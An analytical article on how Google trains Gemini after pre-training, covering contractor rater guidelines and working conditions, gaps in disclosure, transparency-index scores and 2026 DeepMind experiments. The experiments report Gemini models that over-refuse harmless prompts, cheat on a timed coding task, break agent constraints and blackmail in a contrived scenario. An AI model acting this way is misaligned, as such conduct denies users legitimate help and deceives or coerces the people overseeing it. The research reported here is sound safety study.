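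Reinforcement learning can then exaggerate the preference. If the two responses start out equally likely, the textbook objective with $\beta=0.5$ turns the raters' four-to-one preference into odds of 16 to 1. The preference can also carry over to other requests, so the same sentence in the guidelines could put warnings into advice about ladders or frying. A line in the Critic's rubric could have a similar effect without involving raters.

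Both guidelines are defensible. Someone who asks about mixing cleaning products may need a warning more than anything else. A good guideline has to specify when a warning is useful, and outsiders would need to see those details.

### Instructions that journalists saw

*Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg report from July 2023, describes documents that contractors had shared, including guidelines for rating the chatbot's responses. Some tasks had deadlines as short as three minutes. Raters judged helpfulness using six-point guidelines, which covered qualities such as specificity, coherence and how recent the information was. They also had to make sure that responses contained nothing harmful, offensive, overly sexual or misleading.

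To judge whether content was misleading, raters were to rely on what they already knew or on a quick web search. The guidelines for those assessing helpfulness included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one example from the guidelines, an answer about Michael Jackson dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, an error described as minor in the context of the question.

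This is sensible advice for rating helpfulness, since most people who ask who Michael Jackson was don't need the date of one film. It is riskier for medical questions, such as another example in the instructions, which concerned evidence about the right dose of a blood pressure drug. A rater making a quick check could easily prefer a confident, well-organised answer with the wrong dose. The manual fact-checking described in the 1.0 report should catch such errors, but Google used it to evaluate models and doesn't say that it also checked the responses in its preference data.

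The evidence on raters working outside their expertise is second-hand. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, from December 2024, relays a TechCrunch report on internal guidance for contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. Raters could previously skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new guidance read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to judge the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

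Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that the change wouldn't necessarily make Gemini less accurate. That is plausible if Google keeps judgements of style and accuracy separate, since a person with no medical training can tell which of two answers about heart disease is easier to read. But if Google recorded only one overall preference and used it to train a reward model, the clearer answer could score higher than the correct one, and the rater's note would help only if somebody acted on it.

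### What workers say about the job

Contractors' accounts are harder to check than documents, and many contractors spoke anonymously. But the accounts agree on several points, including heavy workloads and little contact with Google.

Six contract workers told Alba that their workload and the complexity of their tasks had grown as Google competed with OpenAI. Contractors said they received minimal training and assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise. One rated two answers about Florida's ban on gender-affirming care for helpfulness and relevance. Ed Stackhouse, who worked for the contractor Appen, said an automated system flagged people for taking too long. Google disputed this.

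Workers at another contractor, Accenture, said they wrote responses themselves. They might write a Shakespearean poem about dragons one day and debug code the next, and their job was to submit as many creative responses as they could.

The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google’s AI bot* (June 2024) describes similar pressure at GlobalLogic. Mariangela Mihai, an anthropologist, said she got through 12,000 queries in four days with a team of four. That is about 38 seconds per query if four people split the work equally and worked eight-hour days. Another worker rated responses on criteria including grammar, clarity and sensitivity.

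The same article comes closest to explaining how GlobalLogic settled disputes. Workers sometimes disagreed about how Gemini should word its answer to a loaded question, such as why white people can't use a particular racial slur. Allison Harbin, a former teacher with a doctorate, said that the people who settled these disagreements and had the final say on the chatbot's ethics were not ethicists. If her account is right, a few people set Gemini's tone on some of its most sensitive subjects, and Google hasn't explained how they made their decisions.

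*The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025), an article in The Nation, reports that by 2025 GlobalLogic expected its content moderators to be 97% accurate and forbade them to ask each other too many questions. To score accuracy, somebody must have decided which answers were correct. The target also gives workers a good reason to guess the expected verdict instead of giving their own.

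Data workers other than Google's contractors also complain about time and training. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Among those with a target time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. About 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks they were not adequately trained for. The survey only loosely supports the accounts of Gemini raters, because it covers work for several technology companies and the union was campaigning on these issues.

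### Did these ratings train Gemini?

The evidence doesn't establish a direct link between the rushed ratings and Gemini's faults. Google told Alba that the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models", and gave Engadget a similar answer the following year.

This seems at odds with the technical reports. Google may mean only that ratings influence Gemini indirectly, through the reward model. Or the contractors in the press reports may have been evaluating models while other people produced the training data. Google told Engadget that ratings in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work, which is consistent with at least some of the contractors' tasks being evaluation.

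The Accenture workers' poems look more like training data, since SFT needs example responses. But Bard was still running on PaLM 2 in September 2023, so the poems may have helped to train that model, Gemini, both or neither. The contractors told Bloomberg they didn't know where the responses they rated came from or where their feedback went.

The later articles are about people who worked specifically on Gemini, which makes a connection more likely, but none of them links a particular task to a particular version. For instance, nobody can use the 2023 guidelines to explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash refused too many harmless questions.

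### Pay, welfare and layoffs

The Gemini 1.0 report says that Google's contracts require vendors to pay data workers at least a local living wage. It also says that raters who judge responses to harmful images do so for a limited time each day and receive special training and access to wellbeing support. The report doesn't define a living wage or give the daily limit in hours.

Press reports put hourly pay as low as $14 in 2023. In 2025, according to Fraizer, generalist raters at GlobalLogic started at $16, while "super raters", who usually had advanced degrees, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work. Whether $14 or $16 is a living wage depends on where the worker lives and how Google calculates a living wage. An hourly minimum can also overstate weekly earnings if workers spend much of the week waiting, unpaid, for tasks. Only 30% of the workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity said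 they were paid for time when no tasks were available.

The accounts of harmful material are troubling, though they may concern different tasks from the image tests. Contractors told Alba they had encountered child sexual abuse material and war footage in routine work on Google products. An internal website that Bloomberg saw offered some of them little more than a telephone counselling line. Rachael Sawyer, who helped train Google's AI to filter out violent and hateful content, told Fraizer she received a waiver acknowledging the risk to her mental health. She didn't sign it, and her conditions didn't change.

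The jobs were also insecure. Appen dismissed six Google raters in June 2023, citing business conditions, and reinstated them later that month after they filed a labour complaint. GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of workers in early 2025, and its team of raters shrank from about 1,800 in January to about 1,400 by May. Losing experienced raters could make ratings less consistent, because they have learned how to apply the guidelines to awkward cases, but no public data shows whether it did.

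GlobalLogic also fired Ricardo Levario, who led a team of super raters, in February 2025. According to *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025), the Alphabet Workers Union alleged that the company had banned discussion of pay on its internal forums and fired him for raising the subject. In a recording the union shared, a manager encourages staff to post memes and jokes but says talk of money and days off is not really "work-appropriate".

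Google told Eidelson that Hitachi, as the employer, was responsible for working conditions, and that Google audits its suppliers against a code of conduct. In 2023, Google had said that suppliers decide pay, hours and which tasks people do. Suppliers could decide pay and still be bound by a contractual minimum wage, but Google's promise depends on these companies, and Google doesn't publish their pay records.

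## What the reports disclose, drop and never state

Google has never published its rater guidelines, and its documents also omit several other parts of Gemini's post-training. The table below covers nine items that an outsider would need to explain how the model behaves. "Stated" means that Google explains at least part of how it handled the item, "named only" means that it mentions the item without explaining it, and "absent" means that it doesn't mention the item. The entries for Gemini 1.5 are based on later documents, and nearly all of them are unknown.

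| Item | 1.0, first text | 1.0, rewritten | 1.5 (second-hand) | 2.0 model cards | 2.5 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT data sources | Stated | Stated | Named only | Named only | Stated |
| Data amounts | Absent | Absent | Unknown | Absent | Absent |
| Reward-model structure | Stated | Named only | Unknown | Named only | Stated |
| Weighting of objectives | Named only | Absent | Unknown | Absent | Named only |
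| Reinforcement learning algorithm | Absent | Absent | Unknown | Absent | Absent |
| Refusal target | Named only | Named only | Unknown | Named only | Stated |
| Tone target | Absent | Named only | Unknown | Named only | Stated |
| Rater guidelines | Absent | Named only | Unknown | Absent | Absent |
| Measured effect of each stage | Absent | Absent | Unknown | Absent | Absent |

The algorithm is the rule that turns rewards into changes to the model. RLHF can use several such rules, so naming it doesn't count as disclosing the algorithm. Google's explanations of where its SFT data came from mostly concern safety examples. Its tone target for Gemini 2.5 covers refusals and lecturing but not flattery. Google came closest to measuring the effect of a single stage in its 2023 test of factuality training, but that test covered SFT and RLHF together.

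### How the account changed

Excluding Gemini 1.5, 7 of the 36 entries are "stated". They concern only four items: the sources of SFT data, the structure of the reward model, when the model should refuse, and what tone it should use. Google has never done more than mention the other five items.

Those five items largely determine how strongly the stated aims affect the model. Two companies could adopt Google's policies, desiderata and RL*F word for word and still train their models differently. One might fill a tenth of its SFT data with refusals and tell raters to prefer a warning when in doubt. The other might include very few refusals and tell raters to mark down warnings the user doesn't need. Google's description of its training would be accurate for both companies, but their chatbots would behave very differently.

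Google has become clearer about its aims. It now publishes its content policies and describes the behavior it wants from Gemini, so a user who gets an odd refusal can at least argue that Gemini broke Google's rules.

Google's account of the reward has changed but hasn't become much more detailed. Google removed the description of a reward model with several heads from the 1.0 report, and someone who reads only the current text won't know that anything was removed. Google later described a Data Reward Model working alongside a Critic. Readers can't tell whether Google stopped using the separate scores or only stopped mentioning them.

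The model cards are the least informative, with no "stated" entry in their column. The 2.5 report also covers the 2.0 models, but it describes one set of methods for the whole family, so it doesn't help explain why the 2.0 models refused more than the 2.5 ones.

### Stanford's transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023, is a useful outside check because it applies the same criteria to every company. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model such as Gemini.) The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point if a company discloses enough to meet a written standard. They cover what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and its distribution and use.

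Two researchers mark each indicator independently and settle disagreements by discussion. The company can then contest the marks or supply more information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two markers agreed 89% of the time and that companies gained almost ten points on average during the response period. A score therefore partly reflects how much work a company put into its answers.

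*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, gave Google 47 points for Gemini 1.0 Ultra in May 2024. Wan and colleagues gave Google 41 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in December 2025.

This fall is poor evidence that Google became less open, because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers adapted 36 from old ones and added 55 new ones. Some indicators became much stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically optimised during post-training.

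The average score fell from 58 to 41, a much larger drop than Google's, although the set of companies also changed. Among the nine companies that appear in both editions, Google rose from eighth place to fifth, mostly because others disclosed less. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral lost 37.

Kevin Klyman, one of the researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues report that the scores were final by then and that another team member independently reviewed his work.

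### Google's marks on post-training

Google earned 20 of 36 points for distribution and use, 13 of 30 for the model itself, and 8 of 34 for what went into it. The indicators on post-training are spread across all three groups.

Stanford CRFM awarded Google one point for disclosing the stages of training and another for disclosing their objectives. Neither point required much detail. Google listed three stages: data filtering with conditional pre-training, SFT, and RLHF. The list is arguably incomplete because it omits the verifiable rewards and the training in how to think that Google mentions in its technical report. The second point only requires a company to explain what each stage is for. Google earned it by writing that SFT and reinforcement learning align the model with its policies and desiderata, without giving a loss function or an algorithm.

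It also earned a point each for the sources and the purpose of its synthetic data, meaning data that models generate.

Google scored zero on all three indicators about data from people:

- **Sources.** Google declined to say where its new human-made data came from, citing safety and security.
- **Instructions.** Asked what it tells the people who produce the data, Google cited a white paper by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group. The paper recommends giving workers verified instructions. Google didn't supply the instructions themselves.
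- **Labour practices.** The standard asks for pay, workers' protections and any country with at least a quarter of the workforce. Google listed good practices, including paying above the local living wage, but gave no figures or countries.

The score of zero for capabilities optimised in post-training is more debatable. Google said its changes had produced gains in coding, factuality, long documents, languages other than English, audio, video and agentic tasks. The markers replied that these were improvements Google had observed, whereas the indicator covers what it had set out to improve. Their reading of the standard is fair, and seven of the 13 companies met the standard, but Google's answer came close to meeting it.

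Google also scored zero on the point that corresponds to the last row of the table, the effect of safety training. To earn it, a company has to report test results from before and after that training, and Google only compared one version of Gemini with another. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI all disclosed enough to earn the point, so a large developer can meet the standard.

Google earned three of the four points for model behaviour policy, slightly above the average. It disclosed which behaviours it prohibits, described the responses it wants, and let users see the model's thinking. It missed the point for the system prompt. A system prompt can also make a chatbot cautious, so outsiders can't be sure whether training caused a needless refusal in the Gemini app.

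The index's behaviour marks are consistent with the table, where Google explains refusal and tone best for Gemini 2.5. But the index mostly measures whether a company disclosed something, and much less how useful the disclosure was. Google received the point on desired responses for quoting its two desiderata and linking to a page about the Gemini app, and it could have kept its rules for difficult cases entirely private and still received the point.

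### Older Gemini models help to train newer ones

Google's most informative answer to Stanford CRFM was that it generates synthetic data for training and evaluation with "our previous and current models" from the Gemini 1.5 and 2.X families. The data can include synthetic voices and text conversations.

An older model could pass on its habits this way. If Gemini 1.5 writes an SFT response that begins with a lecture about safety, and nobody edits it, training teaches the newer model to reproduce the lecture. If Gemini 1.5 writes only the user's question, its influence is weaker, but it may still limit the kinds of question the newer model trains on. For example, it may write many obvious requests for dangerous information and few innocent questions that sound dangerous.

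Using the current model's output is less worrying for reward modelling, because a reward model is most reliable on the kinds of response it was trained on.

Google's stated purposes for its synthetic data match the SFT and RL*F steps in the 2.5 report, but Google didn't say which generation of Gemini it used for each purpose or what share of the data came from models. So Gemini 2.5 may have inherited some of its caution from Gemini 1.5, but nothing Google has published shows that it did.

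Using Gemini for evaluation is a separate concern because, if related models write both the training prompts and the test prompts, both sets may omit the same questions. Google's tests would then miss refusals that ordinary users run into. Google also uses prompts written by people, which are a partial safeguard.

### Do Google's reasons apply to post-training?

Wan and colleagues counted 30 indicators for which Google acknowledged that it doesn't disclose the information. Google gave specific reasons for some of these, mainly data poisoning, reverse engineering and trade secrets. For others, including the amount of training data and the system prompt, it wrote only that it doesn't disclose them. Anthropic was less specific, using one standard sentence about proprietary information for 27 indicators.

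Google gave none of these reasons for keeping rater guidelines or reward weights private. It answered the index's question about instructions by citing the white paper, and the index has no question about reward weights. Still, these reasons are the best available guide to how Google might explain withholding the guidelines and weights.

Data poisoning means planting misleading material where a developer will collect it. Attackers who know that a company trains on a particular website know which pages to alter. This is a good reason to be careful about listing websites but a weaker reason to hide contractors' names, though an attacker could try to get hired by a contractor.

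The risk of data poisoning is a poor reason to withhold rater guidelines, because an attacker who wanted to submit bad ratings would first have to become a rater, and would then receive the guidelines anyway. Reward weights would help an attacker even less, because knowing how heavily safety is weighted doesn't reveal where any data came from.

Google argued that exact figures for computing power, combined with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the data, could help competitors reverse engineer its approach and help attackers find weaknesses.

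Reward weights would reveal little without the scales of the scores. Even with both, a rival would need its own preference data and reward model, and the best weights for its model would probably differ.

The argument for secrecy is stronger with rater guidelines. Detailed guidelines have to explain borderline cases, such as when a request for a violent scene is fiction and when it is a disguised request for instructions. Someone could use that explanation to write a better disguise. People already discover many of these boundaries by trial and error, so secrecy gives limited protection, but it probably helps with a few very dangerous subjects. Google could withhold the pages on weapons and still publish the ones on medical questions, politics and unnecessary warnings.

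Trade secrecy is the best of the three reasons for not publishing the rater guidelines. A competitor could give a good set to its own raters the next day, without running the experiments or making the mistakes behind it. Google has had to show its guidelines to many contractors, some of whom showed theirs to the press, but confidentiality agreements still make it harder for a rival to copy them openly.

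These secrets lose value with age, though. Guidelines from 2023 applied to models that Google has since replaced several times, so publishing them now would probably do it very little harm. Restoring the sentence about the multi-headed reward model would probably do little harm either. Anyone can still read it in an archived copy, so removing it did more to keep ordinary readers uninformed than to stop competitors.

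Google may also have motives it didn't mention. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that disclosing risks could expose them to liability. Copyright has little to do with instructions a company wrote itself. Liability might matter more, since a guideline that tolerates small factual errors could be used against Google in a lawsuit over a wrong dose of medicine. Publishing guidelines on abortion or immigration would also bring political pressure from all sides, and Google might respond by making them too vague to help raters.

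### The case for disclosure

Wan and colleagues argue that transparency helps people hold companies to account, reduces harm from AI and promotes competition. Their paper doesn't try to prove that each indicator produces these general benefits. The case for transparency about post-training is easier to make with specific examples.

If outsiders could see the guidelines given to raters, they could tell a bad rule from a failure of training and would know which change to ask for. For example, Google has acknowledged that Gemini 2.0 Flash might refuse to answer "Do I sound Italian?" The guidelines may have told raters to prefer a refusal whenever a question touched on ethnicity, in which case Google should change the rule. Or they may have told raters to reject only guesses about a stranger, and the model learned to refuse more than that. Then the rule is fine, and Google needs more examples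 of harmless questions.

Google told Stanford CRFM that the Gemini app had more than 400 million monthly users. A guideline about when to add a warning, or how to treat a disputed political question, can shape what many of them read. Many newspapers publish their editorial standards so that readers can object to them, and the argument for doing so is at least as strong for a chatbot that people consult about their health.

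Disclosure would also let others check Google's claims, for example, that its safety training didn't make Gemini noticeably less helpful or that its raters earn a living wage.

Published guidelines would be evidence of what Google wanted, but hurried raters may ignore them and the reward model may learn something nobody intended. Test results are better evidence of how the model behaves, so readers would learn the most from seeing both.

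Companies that disclose more provide some evidence about the harm from disclosure. IBM earned all 34 points for what went into its model, including the one for instructions to data workers. But IBM may have had more to gain from openness than Google and less to lose. It sells mainly to businesses, which have reason to ask how a supplier built its model, and its Granite models are much less prominent than Gemini.

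OpenAI's history suggests that the disadvantage of disclosure grows with competition. In 2022 OpenAI published the instructions it gave InstructGPT's labellers, but in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index it earned only one of the 12 points for disclosing how it acquires data. Wan and colleagues link such reversals to AI's change from a research field into a commercial market.

There is also reason to doubt that security requires companies to withhold so much. Google and Anthropic both cite security when they withhold other information, yet both disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the point for that disclosure. If a company can describe its defences in general terms without weakening them, it should be able to describe much of its post-training in general terms without compromising security.

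Google would probably give away the least by publishing the measured effect of each post-training stage, such as Gemini's refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts after SFT and again after reinforcement learning. Outsiders could then see which stage made the model more cautious. A rival would learn roughly how much each stage contributed, but not how to reproduce it, and an attacker would learn almost nothing. The parts of old guidelines that deal with refusals and tone would be a sensible next disclosure, and more useful than exact reward weights.

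Regulation may not lead to fuller disclosure of post-training. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Wan and colleagues expect this to improve future transparency scores. But rater guidelines and reward weights aren't training data, so a company could probably comply without disclosing them. Google has also signed the accompanying code of practice, which encourages companies to consider publishing more of their documentation but can't require it.

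## 2026: experiments on which training stage shapes Gemini's behaviour

In June 2026, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind published two experiments on Gemini's post-training. One compares models that have had reinforcement learning with models that haven't, a comparison missing from Google's technical reports. Both experiments use Gemini 3 models, whose training Google's official documents describe even more briefly than Gemini 2.5's.

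### Google's documents on Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), released with the model in November, omits Google's promise of one detailed technical report per model family. By early December 2026, Google appeared not to have published a full technical report on Gemini 3 or Gemini 4. It had continued to publish model cards, and Google DeepMind lists nearly 20 for Gemini models newer than the 2.5 series.

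In the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google again describes the post-training data in one sentence, saying it included "different types of instruction tuning data, reinforcement learning data, and human-preference data". Unlike the equivalent sentence in the 2.5 cards, this one includes reinforcement learning data and omits vetting and tool use. Google still lists "Reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" as one of six safety measures, without explaining it.

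The card gives a longer list of training data sources, including users' interactions with Google's models, material from Google's workforce, and synthetic data. But the list covers pre-training and post-training together, so readers can't tell whether any post-training prompts came from users' conversations.

Later documents add little. For training data, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) refers them to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card. In a July summary of Gemini's training data, Google (2026) repeats the sentence on post-training data word for word.

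The Gemini 3.8 Flash card labels the scores for unjustified refusals "lower is better", which clears up their ambiguity. If the same applies to Gemini 3 Pro, its score of +3.7 points means it wrongly refused borderline prompts somewhat more often than 2.5 Pro. Its text violations fell by 10.4 points. Google had made Gemini 2.5 more willing to answer than 2.0, but seems to have moved slightly back towards caution with Gemini 3 Pro.

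The longest document on Gemini 4 is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). It has more than 90 pages, but its "Model Training" section takes up only about one. Most of the rest covers misuse and the risk of losing control of the model.

### Stopping after supervised fine-tuning

For Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only had pre-training, gave them SFT on Gemini's own data mixture, and stopped there. They then compared these SFT-only models with the production versions, the ones Google offers to customers, on several kinds of test:

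- **Refusals.** How often does the model refuse harmless prompts that look harmful, and how often does it give unsafe answers to harmful ones?
- **Dilemmas.** Does the model make the wrong decision in an "alignment dilemma", and does it seem to realise that it is in a test?
- **Rule-breaking by agents.** ODCV, a published benchmark, tests whether a model working as an agent breaks constraints in order to reach its goal.
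- **Reward hacking.** The model has to speed up an algorithm, and a script that it can't edit times the result. Does it cheat?
- **Ordinary use.** The researchers took 50,000 random, anonymised prompts from free users of AI Studio, Google's site for developers, and checked the models' thoughts and responses for various behaviours.

The SFT-only and production models had "remarkably similar" scores across the tests, which the researchers hadn't expected. They conclude that pre-training and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour, and plan to focus on SFT when they try to change it. They warn that the finding may not apply to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini.

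Leaving out all reinforcement learning, including that from human and critic feedback (RL*F), made little difference to whether the model refused too much or too little. The finding is particularly surprising for refusals, because one would expect a model without RL*F to make one of these errors.

The researchers present the results as bar charts with 95% confidence intervals, but don't define how close two scores must be to count as similar. The intervals describe uncertainty in the tests, so they probably don't show how much the scores would vary if the team repeated the SFT.

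Errors by the automatic graders could also hide a real difference. The researchers say that many of the behaviours flagged in the user prompts are probably false positives. Suppose one model misbehaves in 1% of its responses and another in 2%, while the grader wrongly flags 5% of the good responses. The measured rates would be about 6% and 7%, which look similar even though one model misbehaves twice as often.

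If the scores really are close, one of several possible reasons is that SFT left reinforcement learning very little to improve. A model that already handles 98% of the test prompts correctly can gain at most two percentage points.

Or training on coding and mathematics may have made the model less careful, and RL*F may have reversed that. The production model would then score about the same as the SFT-only model, even though removing only RL*F would make it noticeably less careful. To rule this out, Google would have to test a version trained with all the usual reinforcement learning except RL*F.

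### What readers objected to

Readers of Google DeepMind's post on the forum LessWrong raised several objections. One reader suggested that Google's post-training team might just be "bad at safety RL". If so, the experiment reveals a weakness in Google's reinforcement learning but provides little evidence about reinforcement learning in general. That is compatible with the researchers' conclusion, which they limited to Gemini.

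The reader cited Sydney, the erratic early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which they understood to have had reinforcement learning but poor safety training. Another reader replied that the writer Gwern had speculated that Sydney received only SFT. Neither knew for certain, so the example offers little support for the claim.

The first reader also raised a better objection, that the tests might miss whatever reinforcement learning changes. The dilemmas come from a version of Petri, an automated tool for auditing models, that the researchers cut down to a single prompt per test. These tests wouldn't reveal a problem that appears only late in a long conversation. But the coding task takes many steps, and the researchers found similar rates of cheating on it too.

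Other readers asked what counts as SFT. The term could cover only training on ordinary question-and-answer datasets, or all training on example responses, including those a model wrote while following special instructions. The result is less surprising under the broader definition. Readers also asked whether the team had used the same data and settings as production Gemini, and how the models would have scored without SFT. The post specifies Gemini's SFT mixture, which partly answers the question about data, but it doesn't answer the others.

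### Replacing the teacher's responses

On 14 June, in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Google DeepMind reported that when SFT causes an unwanted behaviour, deleting the training examples that display it is often a surprisingly poor remedy. The researchers studied three odd behaviours that Gemini 3 Flash shows after SFT alone.

To test for date confusion, the researchers used 800 prompts asking the model to summarise documents dated 2026, and counted how often it doubted that the year was 2026. Much of the Gemini 3 family's knowledge ends in January 2025, so the doubt is understandable. They also tested how often the model resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived scenario that gave it the opportunity. To test for negative emotion, they repeatedly told the model that it was wrong, and an automatic grader rated the intensity of its emotional language from 0 to 10.

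Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2, doesn't show these behaviours after its own SFT. The two models differ in their pre-training, SFT prompts and SFT responses, and any of these could explain why only one shows the behaviours.

To separate them, the researchers trained several copies of the pre-trained Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data, each with a different set of responses. One set was Olmo's original responses, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote the others. A model that writes responses for another to learn from is called its teacher.

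The copy that learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed date confusion and blackmailed, while the copy that learned from Olmo's original responses largely did neither. Both copies began as the same pre-trained model and saw the same prompts, so the responses must account for most of the difference. Pre-training had not made these two behaviours inevitable in Gemini. The copies that learned from Kimi and GLM also tended to score higher when their teacher did, so the pattern was not specific to Olmo's data.

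A model might refrain from blackmail only because it doesn't notice the opportunity, which is probably why Olmo itself doesn't blackmail. The Gemini copy trained on Olmo's responses noticed the opportunity slightly less often than the other copies, but it was also the least likely to blackmail when it did notice. The training therefore affected both whether the model noticed the opportunity and whether it acted on it.

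But the copies were less confused about the date than their teachers and blackmailed more often, so they were not simply imitating them. The researchers also considered subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a teacher's traits from unrelated data. This is an unlikely explanation because it depends on the teacher and student starting from the same initial parameters, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not.

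### Why deleting examples barely helped

Next, the researchers mixed Gemini's responses with Olmo's in a single training set. When they chose the prompts at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses. Blackmail was more erratic and appeared with fewer Gemini responses.

The researchers then looked for prompts that mattered more than others. For date confusion, they picked out the 734 prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date, and ran four versions of the training.

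| The 734 prompts with a date | The other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | Olmo's responses | Appears |
| Deleted | Olmo's responses | Stays largely absent |
| Olmo's responses | Gemini's responses | Largely disappears |
| Deleted | Gemini's responses | Persists |

The main finding, in the last two rows, is that replacing Gemini's responses to about 7% of the prompts removed the behaviour, while deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. The researchers found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 role-play prompts.

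An invented example shows why the two changes can have such different effects. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a 2026 budget, and the teacher's response begins by questioning the date. If Google deletes this exchange, the model has no example of how to treat such a document, and the teacher's other responses may still contain milder signs of the same scepticism. If Google substitutes a response that just summarises the budget, the model learns what to do instead.

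The researchers say that similar behaviour "leaks in" to fill the gap, but they haven't established how. The model may generalise from mild examples that a filter misses. Or it may infer from thousands of responses what kind of assistant wrote them, and behave as that assistant would in cases the data doesn't cover. The researchers still can't identify which examples transmit the behaviour.

This probably matters for over-refusal too, although the researchers didn't test it. A developer who deletes every needless refusal from the SFT data could find that the model still refuses too much. In the 2.5 report, Google described writing better responses to prompts that Gemini had wrongly refused, and these results suggest that replacing the refusals, rather than just deleting them, was the right choice.

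The researchers' explanation for the blackmail is that Gemini likes to role-play and treats the contrived scenario as another story. Results from the role-play prompts support this, but other results complicate it. Almost every subset of Gemini responses that the team tried affected blackmail. One subset had only 89 prompts, all from the safety dataset WildGuardMix, where either Gemini or Olmo had refused. Using Gemini's responses for those prompts and Olmo's for everything else increased blackmail, even though the 89 prompts made up less than 1% of the data. A fondness for role-play doesn't obviously explain this, unless many of those prompts involved role-play. The blackmail scores were noisy, so this result deserves some caution. If the effect is real, a developer who rewrites a few refusals could change how the model behaves in an unrelated situation.

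### Negative emotion had a different source

Negative emotion fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's SFT prompts with Olmo's, but changing the teacher that wrote the responses made little difference. The cause therefore seems to involve Gemini's prompts. They may include frustrating tasks to which a teacher responds with exasperation, or they may contain too few examples of how to take criticism calmly, leaving the model with habits from pre-training. The researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right, and both may be.

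Pre-training played some part in Gemini's negative emotion. Olmo's pre-trained model showed significantly less negative emotion than Gemini's after both were trained on Olmo's data. Deleting the emotional examples from Gemini's SFT mixture also did not solve the problem.

Changing the teacher did not affect all three behaviours in the same way, which suggests that SFT did not teach the model a single "Gemini personality".

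Some of these oddities may not be unique to Gemini. A reader of Google DeepMind's second post ran a quick test on two of Google's open Gemma models and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The Gemma models doubted the date, but not much more than Qwen did. The reader asked Google DeepMind to publish its 800 prompts to allow a proper comparison. Another comment described Gemini 2.5 Pro becoming convinced, in a long-running experiment with AI agents, that a hostile intelligence was manipulating its surroundings. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests strange behaviour under frustration may predate Gemini 3.

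### Does reinforcement learning matter after all?

Reinforcement learning may well shape how Gemini behaves, even though the first experiment seems to suggest it has little effect. The second experiment shows how a model can acquire behaviour from a teacher trained with reinforcement learning.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is a production model, so its training included reinforcement learning. The copies of Gemini 3 Flash trained on its responses had no reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning had given the teacher a behaviour, the student could have acquired it through SFT alone. Google told Stanford CRFM that it uses previous and current Gemini models to generate training data, so the same thing may happen in the production models. The researchers also say that once a teacher has a desirable behaviour, for example through reinforcement learning, it is easier to pass on to later models.

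Suppose Google uses reinforcement learning to teach one generation of Gemini to answer harmless questions about locks, then uses that model to write SFT responses for the next generation. The newer model would learn to answer such questions before its own reinforcement learning began. An experiment on the newer model would show no effect of reinforcement learning on this behaviour, even though the behaviour came from the earlier model's reinforcement learning. A fairer test would use SFT responses written by people, or by models that had never had reinforcement learning.

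The stages also interact within a single model. Under the textbook RLHF objective, two responses that earn the same reward keep the odds relative to each other that they had after SFT. Suppose that, after SFT, a model solves a coding problem honestly nine times as often as it cheats, and the automatic check gives both the same reward. Reinforcement learning will make both more common and failed attempts rarer, but honest solutions will still outnumber cheating by nine to one.

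Training may exaggerate the initial difference. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a follow-up post from July 2026, describes "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which the solution a model learns depends on the strategies it happens to try early on. The post also notes that rewards generally don't depend on the model's internal processing or its written reasoning, so two models could earn the same reward for different reasons, depending on how they started. If this is right, SFT matters partly because it determines which habits reinforcement learning will strengthen, and there may be no clear answer to which stage is responsible.

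The first experiment also didn't separate the effects of SFT from those of pre-training, and Google again lists conditional pre-training among its safety measures for Gemini 3 Pro. The teacher experiment shows that responses matter more than pre-training for date confusion and blackmail, but nobody has published a similar result for refusals. The simplest next step would be to run the refusal tests on the pre-trained models, though the results would be hard to interpret because models without SFT often don't answer questions.

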